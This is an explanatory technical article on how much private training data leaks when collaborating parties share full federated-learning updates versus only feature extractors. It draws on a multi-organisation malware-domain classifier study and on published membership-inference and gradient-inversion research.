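# Privacy exposure when sharing feature extractors and when sharing full model updates

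## The two ways of sharing, and a case that used both

Collaborative machine learning lets several parties, such as hospitals, companies or phone owners, build models from all their data by exchanging model parameters instead of records. In federated learning, the best-known arrangement, each participant repeatedly sends updates to all the parameters of a shared model. In other arrangements, participants share only the feature extractor, which turns an input into numerical features, and keep the part that makes the final decision. In both cases, what they share is derived from private data, and whoever receives it may be able to recover some of that data. The choice between these arrangements depends partly on how much a recipient can recover and whether withholding part of the model makes recovery much harder.

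### Layers, gradients and rounds

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable parameters called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. A classifier can be divided into two parts. The feature extractor turns the raw input into a list of features, called the feature vector. The classification head, which is the last layer or last few layers, turns that vector into a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". The head is often tiny. In a classifier with two classes, it can be a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

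Training needs labelled examples and a loss, a number that grows as the scores get further from the right label. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A training step moves each parameter slightly in the direction opposite its entry, changing the parameters w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the step size. Software computes the gradient backwards from the output, through the head and then the extractor, so the extractor's entries depend on the head's weights and the label as well as the input.

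McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). It is a way to train a model on photos and typed text that never leave people's phones. A server picks some phones at random and sends them the current model. Each phone computes an update from its own data and returns it. The server applies the combined updates to the model and starts the next round.

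In the simplest version, FedSGD, a participant computes one gradient over all its records and sends that. The server averages the gradients, weighting each participant by its number of records, and takes a single step:

w_new = w − η · Σ (n_k / n) · g_k

Here participant k holds n_k of the n records in total, and g_k is its gradient. Deep networks need many such steps and phones have slow uplinks, so federated averaging (FedAvg) has each participant take many steps on its own copy before it reports back. A participant with 600 records that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps and sends one model. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way. The server can subtract the model it sent out from the one that comes back, and the difference is the full update. This update amounts to one gradient under FedSGD and a blend of many under FedAvg.

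How well parameter averaging works depends on whether the models started from the same weights. In one test, the Google team trained two small digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of their parameters was a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but did better on the full training set than either classifier when they had started from the same weights. Averaging works in a federated round because every party starts from the server's current model. It isn't guaranteed to work for parties that train alone from their own starting points.

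McMahan and colleagues argued that a model update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will generally contain much less. However, they pointed out that if a model's input is a count of each word a person typed, the gradient is non-zero only at those words, so it reveals exactly which words the person typed.

### Sending everything, or only the extractor

Under full-update sharing, every parameter travels in every round, the head's included, and all the parties end up with the same model.

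Repeated extractor sharing also trains in rounds, but participants don't share the head. Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version, FedPer, in *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers*. Each participant initializes its own head with random weights. In every round, the server sends out the extractor, and each participant attaches its head, trains the two together on its own data, and returns only the extractor for averaging. The participant keeps its updated head private. The private part can include more than the last layer, and in the paper's image classification comparison with FedAvg, it also included the last block of convolutional layers.

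*Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedRep, which splits local training into two stages. The participant first holds the extractor fixed and takes many steps on its head. It then holds the head fixed and updates the extractor, which it sends to the server. Collins and colleagues reasoned that a head close to its best makes the extractor update more accurate. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Personalized Federated Learning via Gaussian Generative Modeling*, describe this kind of split as a prevalent strategy. They also list FedBABU, a variant in which participants train the extractor under a fixed common head and tune the head to their own data only at the end.

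In one-time extractor sharing, each party trains a complete classifier alone, removes the head and shares the extractor once rather than in rounds. Recipients can't reliably average the extractors because they may have different starting points, so they run them side by side and train a new head on the combined features.

Some methods combine the two ways of sharing. Diao, Li and He (2023), in *Exploiting Label Skews in Federated Learning with Model Concatenation*, studied participants whose classes barely overlap. They gave one participant only classes 0 and 2 of an image dataset and another only classes 1 and 9. Accuracy on each participant's own classes rose during local training and dropped sharply each time the models were averaged, even though both participants began the round from the same model. Their method, FedConcat, groups participants with similar classes, runs ordinary federated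 averaging inside each group, and then places the groups' frozen extractors side by side. All participants train the new head jointly, so it is no longer private.

### Why people keep part of the network back

The main motive for sharing only the extractor is accuracy when data differ between parties. Arivazhagan and colleagues considered tasks such as rating photographs, where two users can give the same picture different marks, so no single model can satisfy both. Collins and colleagues showed that, for a linear model with one shared head, the best achievable model uses the average of everyone's ideal heads, and its error grows with the distance between them. If two participants rely on the same features but have exactly opposite tastes, their ideal heads average to zero and the shared model outputs zero for both. A shared extractor with two private heads would fit both perfectly.

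The effect also appears in real data, which are less tidy. Pautrel, Bouchard and colleagues (2026), in *Personalised federated learning for Riemannian and Euclidean EEG decoding*, trained networks to recognise imagined movements from recordings of brain activity, with each person as one participant. Keeping the head local raised the accuracy of one network, SPDNet, from 52.6 to 68.3 percent on a dataset of nine people and four movements, and by 9.9 and 3.4 points on two other datasets. A second network, EEGNet, improved on two of the datasets and did slightly worse on the third.

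Another motive is to reduce traffic, and the savings depend on the scheme. Leaving out the head cut the parameters that SPDNet's participants sent per round by 21 to 61 percent, but those networks have between 900 and 2,677 parameters, and the head makes up a large part of them. In the larger digit classifier that McMahan and colleagues used, the last layer accounts for about 5,000 of the 1,663,370 parameters, or 0.3 percent, so leaving it out would save almost nothing. One-time sharing saves far more because it replaces many rounds with a single exchange. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (Amato, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of single-round methods, points out that ordinary federated traffic grows with the number of participants times the number of rounds, and counts each extra round as another chance for sensitive information to leak.

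That last argument belongs to the third motive, a hope for privacy. *Personalized Federated Deep Learning for Pain Estimation From Face Images* (2021) describes a system with local output layers and argues in a footnote that rebuilding the faces would still be very difficult because the feature maps (the extractor's outputs) stay private. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedeCouple*, add reference points in feature space to a split model and similarly hold that these preserve privacy inherently because they are never transmitted. Information that is never sent can't be intercepted, but the part of the model that is sent may still reveal the same information. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, researchers have shown in a wide variety of settings that model updates are not private in themselves. Pautrel and colleagues, who share only an extractor,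 also warn that the parameters they transmit may leak information.

### Four organisations and the names that malware invents

One study ran both approaches on the same sensitive data. Malware on an infected computer has to contact its operator for instructions. A fixed address would be easy to block, so many malware families use a domain generation algorithm, which produces large numbers of pseudo-random domain names for the computer to look up one after another. The operator runs the same algorithm and registers a few of the names in advance, so all the other lookups fail. A classifier that detects machine-generated names among failed lookups can therefore identify an infected computer before it receives any instructions.

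In *The More, the Better?*, Drichel, Holmes and colleagues (2021) asked whether organisations could benefit from training such a classifier together. Malicious names are public, and the researchers drew on an archive of about 126 million from 95 malware families. The harmless failed lookups are sensitive because typing errors hint at the websites that staff visit, and requests from misconfigured or outdated software reveal weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. The researchers could not use public lists of popular websites as harmless examples instead, because classifiers they trained on such lists raised false alarms on 33 to 59 percent of the real harmless names.

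The four parties were RWTH Aachen University (about 26 million distinct failed names from one month); Masaryk University in the Czech Republic (8 million from one month); CESNET, an association of 27 Czech institutions (362,000 from one day); and Siemens (21 million from one month). For each party, the team drew a training set of about 446,000 names, half of them malicious, and a separate test set half that size. They repeated everything five times, with three kinds of network. The figures below are for Endgame, a recurrent network that processes a name character by character.

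In all three networks, the head was the single final layer, which performs a logistic regression. For one-time extractor sharing, each organisation trained a whole classifier on its own names and sent everything except the last layer to the others. Each then set up its own extractor and the received ones in parallel, joined their outputs into one long vector and put a new, untrained layer on top. It froze the extractors and trained only the new layer, on its own data. Four organisations ended up with four different classifiers, all containing the same four extractors. The team said it hoped that sharing fewer layers would reduce the leak.

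The federated variant had no central server. Every organisation sent its weight updates to all the others and each averaged them itself, so all held the same model after each exchange. The team varied the starting point (random weights or a model first trained on public names) and the timing of the exchange (after each pass through the data or only once every local model had stopped improving). With random weights and late exchange, Endgame's detection rate fell from 99.9 percent to 55 percent, probably because the four organisations' models had settled on solutions too far apart to average into a working model. The best variant for Endgame started from a model trained on a random selection of public names and exchanged updates after every pass.

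The team judged the classifiers mainly by the false positive rate, the share of harmless names that a classifier flags as malicious.

| Endgame, false positive rate | Each party alone | One-time extractor sharing | Best federated variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case (all test networks) | 0.01703 | 0.01133 | 0.00823 |
| Own networks, four parties sharing | 0.00315 | 0.00293 | 0.00575 |
| Networks outside the group, three parties sharing | 0.02166 | 0.01796 | 0.01397 |

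On average over all the networks, federated learning halved the false alarms and extractor sharing cut them by a third. For an organisation that mostly watches its own traffic, however, extractor sharing did better. On that traffic, the federated model raised 83 percent more false alarms than a classifier the organisation trained alone, and its false-alarm rate rose with every party that joined (0.00351 with two, 0.00458 with three). Extractor sharing improved slightly with each new party. The difference is probably because averaging blurs the features specific to one network, while frozen extractors preserve them and the local head can use whichever extractors help. The gain from extractor sharing on an organisation's own network was small, 22 fewer false alarms per 100,000 harmless names, but it appeared in all three kinds of network. The two other approaches tested, voting among complete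 classifiers and training a new classifier on labels from the other parties, produced more false alarms on average than no collaboration.

These rates overstate how well the classifiers work. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) found that classifiers of this type, trained on an older recording from the Aachen network, rely on shortcuts. About 7.6 percent of the harmless training names were not valid domain names, whereas every malicious name was valid, so a classifier could learn to treat invalid names as harmless. Putting "www." in front of malicious names turned 74 percent of correct detections into misses. Many harmless names contained the university's own domain, so a classifier could score well on the university's traffic by recognising that domain. Drichel and Meyer examined one neural network in detail and confirmed that the shortcuts also work against the recurrent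 type. I expect the shortcuts to distort the own-network figures most. They also matter for privacy, because an extractor that reacts to an organisation's internal names carries a trace of them to whoever receives it.

### A privacy judgement without an attack

When researchers assess what such an exchange reveals, they usually assume an honest-but-curious adversary, meaning a participant or server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives.

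- Membership inference decides whether a known record, or a known participant, was in the training data.
- Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from a gradient or an update.
- Model inversion searches for inputs that make a finished model produce a given output or feature vector.
- Label recovery works out which classes a participant's data contained, and how many examples of each.
- Trait inference deduces a property of a participant or its data that nobody trained the model to predict.

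Drichel and colleagues assessed some of these attacks for their two successful schemes. They conceded that a party that receives an extractor has white-box access to it, so it can read the weights and compute gradients on any input. They still rated model inversion a minor threat, because the attack performs poorly in practice against complex networks and because rebuilding a true input requires the feature vector it produced, which never leaves its owner. They were more cautious about membership inference. The usual attack works on the output of a complete classifier. In theory, someone could redefine it for a partial model, but they knew of no research that had done so.

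Federated learning worried them more. Earlier work had shown that anyone who can inspect a participant's gradient updates may be able to reconstruct or infer sensitive data. They therefore recommended secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, and thought four parties could easily run it. Membership inference would still be a threat, because it can target the finished shared model. They pointed to differential privacy as a defense. It adds noise to provably limit the leak but reduces accuracy, and they left it to others to assess by how much.

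These privacy claims rest on argument, not experiment. All 13,440 evaluation runs in the study measured detection accuracy, and it included no attack on either scheme. The reasoning about feature vectors is sensible, but it covers only an attack that tries to rebuild the inputs from them. An adversary who already has a list of candidate names does not need to rebuild anything to find out which of them an organisation's computers looked up.

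The closest thing to a measurement is *Sharing FANCI Features* (Holmes, Drichel and Meyer, 2021), from the same group. The researchers gave the attacker the feature vectors, which extractor sharing withholds, and trained a network to turn them back into domain names. The reconstructions were poor. However, the features were 45 hand-picked quantities, such as the length of a name or its proportion of vowels, and the researchers estimate that each feature vector corresponds on average to about 10^337 possible names. The program that computes the features is also public and fixed, so it contains no information about anyone's data. A trained extractor instead computes whatever features training made useful, and its weights are a product of the private names.

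The 2021 comparison also changed two things at once. One-time extractor sharing withholds the head and replaces a long series of updates with one finished extractor, so the study cannot show which change would account for a difference in privacy. Drichel and colleagues did not try repeated extractor sharing, which separates the two changes. It keeps the feature vectors local, as in the scheme they thought fairly safe, but sends out fresh updates computed from private records in every round, as in the scheme they thought needed protection.

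## Listing what each scheme lets an adversary see

An attack can only use numbers that somebody receives, so the first step in judging a scheme is to write down who receives what, how often, and whether each item comes from one participant or is an average over several. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, call this list the adversary's view. For each protocol they compare, they write out the most revealing view that any adversary could have and estimate privacy against it.

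### Server, participant and outsider

In ordinary federated learning, the server sees the most because it receives each selected participant's update separately and knows who sent it. Another participant receives only the new global model but can subtract the previous one to get the round's average update. An outsider who obtains the final model has only one set of parameters. NIST, the US standards agency, also separates attacks on model updates from attacks on the trained model, and notes that a trained model can leak information whether or not it was produced by federated learning.

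Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, measured how much the server's better view helps an attacker. Four participants trained an image classifier, and an attacker had to say whether a given image was in the training data. Random guessing would be right half the time. A server that only watched was right 85.1 percent of the time, and a participant that only watched was right 73.1 percent of the time. The gap was smaller with hospital records, where the server was right 66.4 percent of the time and the participant 62.4 percent. Both attackers had the advantage of training their attack on thousands of records whose membership they already knew.

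Averaging protects less when fewer parties contribute. If two participants with equal amounts of data train together, each can double the new global model and subtract its own model to recover the other's exactly. In the same image experiment, a participant's accuracy was 89.0 percent with two participants and 67.2 percent with five. A coalition can also use subtraction, and Yıldırım and colleagues consider the case where every client but one colludes. The colluders know which of them took part in each round, so they can work out when the remaining client did and isolate its update each time.

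The averaging method can also reveal information to the server. The version of FedPer in the survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) weights each participant by its number of records, so the server needs that number. In FedRep, Collins and colleagues weight all selected participants equally, so the server doesn't need it.

What a party can see matters here, whatever its title. In the domain-name study, each of the four organisations sent its federated updates directly to the others, so all of them saw what a server would normally see.

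An honest-but-curious adversary is passive, while an active one breaks the protocol to see more. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) describes malicious adversaries that modify the model's architecture or parameters to increase the leakage. Nasr and colleagues' server could also withhold the other participants' updates from its target. The target's model then kept more traces of its own data, and the attack's accuracy rose from 85.1 to 89.0 percent. According to *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023), defenders can identify active attackers by monitoring the messages, a risk that a passive adversary doesn't run. One-time extractor sharing gives an active adversary little opportunity to interfere, because the owner finishes training before sharing anything, unless the adversary supplied the model from which the owner started.

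### What a recipient can read and compute

Under full-update sharing, the recipient holds a complete network. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) gives typical assumptions for a passive adversary. The adversary knows the architecture, the initial parameters and the gradient updates, but has no access to the participants' data and no prior knowledge of their distribution.

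With the full model, the adversary can run any input through the network and read the class scores and the activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next. If it also has a label for the input, it can compute the loss and the gradient of that loss with respect to every parameter. Nasr and colleagues built their attack on this gradient. Training pushes the gradient towards zero on the records it uses, so an unusually small gradient suggests that a record was used in training.

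If participants keep the head private, the adversary can still read every activation up to the feature vector, but it gets no class scores and no loss, so it can't compute the gradient of the classification loss directly. It can instead differentiate a quantity that depends only on the features, such as the distance between its input's feature vector and a target vector. It can also train its own head on labelled examples and differentiate the loss computed through that head. How well this gradient approximates the real one depends on how closely the substitute head resembles the private one.

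Some schemes give the server a substitute for the participants' heads. In *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026), participants keep their heads private, but the server sends out a "teacher" head along with the extractor and recalibrates that head on data it holds. The server therefore always has a working head for the current extractor, although it isn't any participant's head.

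### A finished extractor can reveal a difference

Sharing a feature extractor only once can still reveal a model update. Many parties start training from a public model, so any recipient can subtract the public weights from the finished ones and obtain the total change from private training.

Such a difference can reveal the mixture of classes in the training data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language models BERT and GPT-2 on sets of 5,000 texts with varying mixtures of classes, then tried to recover each mixture from the public starting weights and the final weights. They built 15 artificial checkpoints between the starting and final weights and measured, at each, how strongly labelled examples from each class would have pulled the model towards its final weights. A small network, trained on runs with known mixtures, converted these measurements into proportions.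 The estimated share of a class was off by an average of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares. Real checkpoints saved during training gave worse estimates than the artificial ones, probably because real training paths are noisy.

The attack used 2,500 labelled examples from the same source as the training data, and it worked on whole models. Someone with only an extractor would need a substitute head to compute the same gradients, and Huang and colleagues did not test that. Like *WARP*, *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses both the initial and final weights. It assumes the attacker also knows the optimisation method, and it looks for data that would be as effective for fine-tuning as the real data.

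The attacker may not need the exact starting point. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of fine-tuned language models with those of earlier versions. An automated investigator identified the purpose of the fine-tuning about equally well whether the earlier version was the chat model that had been fine-tuned or the base model from which that chat model was made. The fine-tuning in these experiments was deliberately narrow, which probably makes the traces stronger than usual. If a party instead starts from random weights that it never discloses, recipients see only the final weights and can't compute the difference.

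### Parallel extractors stay separate

In federated learning, averaging gives participants some protection from one another. One-time extractor sharing has no averaging step, so each extractor comes from a single party's data. With four parties, as in the study by Drichel and colleagues, each party receives three extractors and knows who sent each one.

Under one-time sharing, an outsider who obtains one party's finished classifier gets all four separate extractors and that party's head, whereas full-update sharing would expose one averaged model. A party that agrees to one-time sharing therefore has to consider where the other parties will deploy their classifiers, because each one contains its extractor.

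### The server may know the first head

In repeated extractor sharing, privacy depends partly on who initializes each participant's head. Arivazhagan and colleagues had each participant initialize its own at random, but in the survey's version of FedPer, the server initializes the private layers. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), which applies FedRep to engine data, starts every client from the random heads in the round-0 model and keeps the heads local from then on. In *GDBR*, Zhang and Chow (2024) study a closely related scheme in which clients encrypt the head's gradients. The server sends out the complete model at the start, so it knows the head in the first round, and then receives only each client's extractor gradients. Zhang and Chow use the server's knowledge to recover labels.

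How long knowledge of the server's head stays useful depends on the training procedure. A participant that computes a single gradient and sends the extractor's part uses exactly the head that the server handed out, but over many steps the head drifts. FedRep trains the head first, so even a participant's first extractor update is computed with a head that has already changed.

The round that matters is each participant's first, which may come late in the run. In FedRep, participants update their heads only in rounds when the server selects them, so one first selected in round 40 still starts with the initial head, which the server knows.

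In *FedBABU* (2021), the server and all the clients know the head's values in every round. The head is never sent after the start, but it is common to all clients and stays fixed until the final local tuning, when it becomes private.

### How much does withholding the head hide?

For example, a small network that classifies 28 by 28 pixel images into ten classes can have 784 inputs, a layer of 128 units and ten outputs. Its extractor then has 784 × 128 weights and 128 biases, or 100,480 parameters. Its head has 128 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 1,290 parameters. Withholding the head therefore hides 1,290 of the 101,770 parameters, or 1.3 percent.

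That percentage is a poor guide to the information hidden, because the numbers in a gradient depend heavily on one another. For one training record, with biases left aside, the two parts of the gradient are:

head: (p − y) hᵀ

extractor: d xᵀ, where d = s ⊙ Wᵀ(p − y)

Here x is the input, h is its feature vector, p holds the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. W holds the head's weights. With the common ReLU activation, the vector s is 1 for each active unit and 0 for the rest. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

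Each of the 100,352 entries in the extractor's part is the product of one of the 128 numbers in d and one of the 784 numbers in x. Every non-zero row is the input image multiplied by one number, so withholding the head does not hide the image. The head's part contains the feature vector h, which anyone who has x and the extractor can compute.

Withholding the head hides W and keeps the adversary from reading p − y directly. That vector has only ten entries, but they contain the label. They also affect the shared part through d, where W mixes them. An adversary who knows W can try to undo the mixing, with up to 128 equations for ten unknowns, but one who doesn't know W has a much harder problem. So the withheld 1.3 percent may matter a great deal for hiding labels and very little for hiding the image. With a batch of records, the gradient is an average of such products, and separating them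 takes more work.

Nasr and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on a finished image classifier, using the output of one layer at a time. The attacks identified training images with 74.6 percent accuracy from the class scores and 74.1 percent from the output of the layer below, which a shared extractor would also produce. The classifier had memorised a lot, with 99 percent accuracy on its training images and 44 percent on new ones, so both figures are high.

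### One hundred rounds or one release

If a participant with the same small network takes part in each of 100 rounds, the server receives 10,177,000 numbers from it under full-update sharing and 10,048,000 under repeated extractor sharing. A one-time extractor contains 100,480 numbers. Leaving out the head therefore reduces the traffic by 1.3 percent, and sharing the extractor only once reduces the remainder by 99 percent.

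Each update also covers a shorter part of the training run. If a participant takes 240 steps in each of 100 rounds, the server gets 100 differences that each cover 240 steps. An extractor shared once, with a public starting point, gives one difference for all 24,000 steps. If the server selects only some participants each round, each participant sends fewer updates. One selected in a tenth of the rounds sends about ten.

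An adversary can learn more from late observations than from early ones. Nasr and colleagues let the server see five snapshots of an image classifier's training. The server identified members of the training set with 57.4 percent accuracy using snapshots from passes 5 to 25 through the data, and with 85.1 percent accuracy using snapshots from passes 100 to 300. They attribute this to networks learning general features first and unusual individual records later. An extractor shared once gives the adversary only one observation, but it comes from the end of training.

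Differential privacy bounds how much privacy is lost over repeated releases. Its parameter ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Under the basic rule for combining releases, which Yıldırım and colleagues use, the ε values add up, so one hundred releases with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10.

Yıldırım and colleagues also compared two views on handwritten characters. In one protocol, each client added noise to its update in every round, and colluders could isolate those noisy updates. In the other, the clients trained on encrypted models and decrypted only a noisy final one. The estimated ε was 7.26 for the first protocol and 4.32 for the second, which also gave a more accurate model. Part of the gap arises because noise added to an average hides each person's contribution better than the same method applied to separate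 updates. The number of releases also mattered. When the clients decrypted noisy copies during training as well, privacy improved as they did so less often.

Sharing only the extractor each round can also take fewer rounds than sharing full updates. In *Privacy Assessment of Federated Learning using Private Personalized Layers* (2021), which used motion data to recognise activities, FedPer reached 90 percent accuracy on one dataset after 12 rounds, while full-update sharing took 100. Stopping at that accuracy would have reduced the updates sent by 88 percent, far more than the head's size would suggest.

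### Schemes and observables

Shao and colleagues sort published attacks by what the attacker receives, and the table applies the same idea to the three schemes. It leaves out attacks on the feature vectors of private records, because no participant sends those vectors in any of these schemes. An entry means that an attack can use the observable, but the attack may still fail. For example, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that a passive server is unlikely to reconstruct images by optimisation in modern, performance-tuned systems, even when it has a gradient from a single image.

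| What the adversary sees | Full updates | Repeated extractor sharing | One-time extractor sharing | Attack it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Whole model, every round | Extractor, every round | Each party's extractor, once | Membership inference, model inversion, trait inference |
| One participant's difference | Server, every round, all parameters | Server, every round, extractor only | Every recipient, once, if it knows the starting point | Gradient inversion, membership inference, trait inference, label recovery |
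| Average difference | Every participant, every round | Every participant, every round, extractor only | None | Membership and trait inference about the group; one participant's update if the others collude |
| Activations on the adversary's inputs | All layers and class scores | Up to the feature vector | Up to the feature vector, separately for each party | Membership inference |
| Loss gradient on the adversary's inputs | Exact | Approximate, through a substitute head; exact while the head is known | Approximate, through a substitute head | Membership inference |
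| Head's values | Every round | Private, unless the server supplied the first head; known throughout in FedBABU | Private, unless the owner releases its classifier | Label recovery, more accurate gradient inversion |
| Head's gradient | Server, every round | Never | Never | Label recovery |
| Number of records | Server, if it weights the average by size | Server, if it weights the average by size | Not needed | Helps isolate one participant's update from an average |

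## Testing whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, the adversary already has a record, such as a patient's file or a domain name, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer alone can be sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts cancer, where anyone who learns that a patient's record was used in training may conclude that the patient has cancer. A related attack, which researchers have tried on motion data, tests whether a participant, rather than a single record, was part of the training.

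### Why training leaves a trace

Training directly lowers the loss on the training records, and it lowers the loss on other records only as far as they resemble the training records. A large network is therefore usually more confident on the records it trained on. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for a training image and 0.60 for a similar image from outside the training set. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.01 for the first image and 0.51 for the second.

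The gradients differ as well. The head's gradient for one record is (p − y)hᵀ, and the correct class's entry in p − y is −0.01 for the training image and −0.40 for the other. If the two feature vectors are about the same size, the gradient for that class's weights is about 40 times as large for the outside image. In a network trained on shopping records, Nasr and colleagues found that the last layer's gradient shrank during training for members of the training set, but not for non-members.

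The simplest attack picks a loss threshold and labels every record below it a member of the training set. This can mislabel easy records, since a clear picture of an orange may get a loss near zero even if the network never trained on it. Better attacks estimate what the model would have output for the same record without training on it. To do this, the attacker can train imitations of the target, called shadow models, on similar data, knowing which records each one used.

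### The white-box attack of 2018

Bai and colleagues trace research on membership inference in federated learning back to the attack by Nasr and colleagues. For each candidate record, the attacker collects every layer's output, the class scores, the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's weights. A separate small network condenses each item, and a final network combines the results into an estimated probability that the record was in the training data. In federated learning, the attacker collects the same items from several rounds and stacks them, so the attack can also use how they change.

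The attacker normally trains these networks on records whose membership it knows. Without such records, it can train a network to compress each candidate's loss, confidence and gradient size into one number, split the candidates into two clusters, and label the cluster with the smaller gradients as members. On a trained DenseNet, a large image classifier, this attack was correct 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent with known members and 64.2 percent with a shadow model.

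The federated experiments with four participants tested the attack on a DenseNet model trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes.

| Attacker | Only watches | Raises the loss on candidates | Isolates its target | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 72.2% | 76.7% | not possible | not possible |
| Server | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% |

The attacker raises the loss on a candidate record by adding its gradient to the parameters instead of subtracting it, then sends the modified parameters back into the training. If a participant has that record, its next local training sharply reduces the loss; otherwise the loss stays high. After several rounds, the two cases are easy to tell apart. A server can isolate a participant by withholding the other participants' updates from it.

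The participant's figures may be a little high. CIFAR-100 is too small for four separate training sets of 30,000 images, so the sets overlapped, and an image that several participants use probably affects the average more.

#### Results by layer

Nasr and colleagues also attacked finished classifiers using one layer's gradient at a time. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, the attack's accuracy was 75.1 percent with the last layer's gradient and fell with each earlier layer, to 74.6, 73.5 and 72.6 percent. Using all four gradients together gave 75.15 percent. They attribute the pattern to early layers picking out simple features that occur in all images, while late layers fit the particular training set more closely.

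Withholding the last layer's gradient would therefore have lowered this attacker's score by half a percentage point. But the attacker computed the other layers' gradients through the real head, which the recipient of an extractor doesn't have.

Gradients helped the test more on DenseNet than on ResNet, a smaller classifier. On DenseNet, adding gradients to the class scores raised the test's accuracy from 67.7 percent (the figure in the paper's results table; its introduction says 54.5 percent) to 74.3 percent. On ResNet, accuracy rose only from 62.2 to 64.3 percent. The two classifiers had similar gaps between accuracy on training images and on new ones, 18 points for DenseNet and 16 for ResNet, but DenseNet had 25.6 million parameters and ResNet had 1.7 million. A small accuracy gap is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe to share.

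#### Results by round

Because of limited computing power, the server always observed five passes through the data. The experiments varied which five it observed, and later passes revealed more, but they did not vary the number, so they can't show how the number of observations affects accuracy. The nearest comparison is between five observations by the server and one finished model. The five observations gave higher accuracy for AlexNet (85.1 against 75.1 percent) and DenseNet (79.2 against 74.3 percent), but slightly lower accuracy for hospital records (66.4 against 68.3 percent) and shopping records (72.4 against 73.4 percent). Nasr and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to averaging, which dilutes each participant's contribution. The training sets also differed in size.

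Another of their experiments resembles one-time sharing from a known starting point. They trained a DenseNet on 60 percent of the data, fine-tuned it on the rest and gave the attacker both versions. The attacker distinguished the fine-tuning records from unseen records with 71.5 percent accuracy, and from the original training records with 63.3 percent accuracy. However, both versions were complete classifiers, so the experiment did not test sharing a feature extractor alone.

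### What an accuracy figure hides

Nasr and colleagues tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members. *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning* (Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi, 2025) defines accuracy for such tests as the average of the true positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker flags, and the share of non-members it correctly identifies as non-members. A real list of candidates rarely has equal numbers of each.

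Suppose an adversary has 10,000 candidate domain names, and 100 of them are in an organisation's training data. An attack with 79.2 percent accuracy and equal error rates flags 79 of the 100 members. It also wrongly flags 20.8 percent of the 9,900 non-members, which is 2,059 names. Only 79 of the 2,138 flagged names are members, a precision of 3.7 percent. Picking names at random would give a precision of 1 percent, so the attack can narrow a long list, but a flag is weak evidence that any single name was in the training data.

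An attack that flags few records can be more dangerous than one with higher accuracy. If an attack catches 10 percent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of non-members, its accuracy on a test set split evenly between the two groups is about 55 percent, close to guessing. But on a list of 10,000 records that includes 100 members, it flags about 20 records, and half of them are members. Researchers therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members caught when the threshold is strict enough to flag only 1 percent or 0.1 percent of non-members, for example.

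Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. A high AUC can also mislead, because the attack may still catch few members at a low false positive rate. *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning* (Chang, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that thresholds the size of the gradient. It had an AUC of 0.893 on CIFAR-100 but caught only 5.2 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate.

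### Following a record through the rounds

Bai and colleagues divide attacks on federated learning into those that use the exchanged updates and those that use the trend in the model's outputs. Chang and colleagues used a trend. They noticed that the model's confidence in the right answer rises faster over the rounds for members than for non-members, and they fitted a straight line to each record's confidence. With c_u as the confidence in round u, the slope after t rounds is:

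b = Σ 6(2u − t − 1) / (t(t² − 1)) · c_u

A record whose confidence is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in three successive rounds has a slope of 0.3, while one whose confidence is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has a slope of 0.1. The attacker flags records as members if their slope is above a threshold, which it sets using a modest number of known non-members.

The main test used four parties, each with 4,500 CIFAR-100 training images, and a network that learned all of its training images but classified only 34 percent of new ones correctly. Using one party's local models as a server would see them, the slope attack identified 54.4 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with 6.6 percent for the best earlier attack the team tested. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the network classified 72 percent of new images correctly and the slope attack identified 12.9 percent of members.

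The attack also takes little computation. Participants already compute the confidence on their own records to monitor training, so the team proposed that they use the attack to audit their own exposure. It added about 1.2 seconds per round, compared with 2.3 seconds for local training and 860 seconds for attacks that need a gradient for every record.

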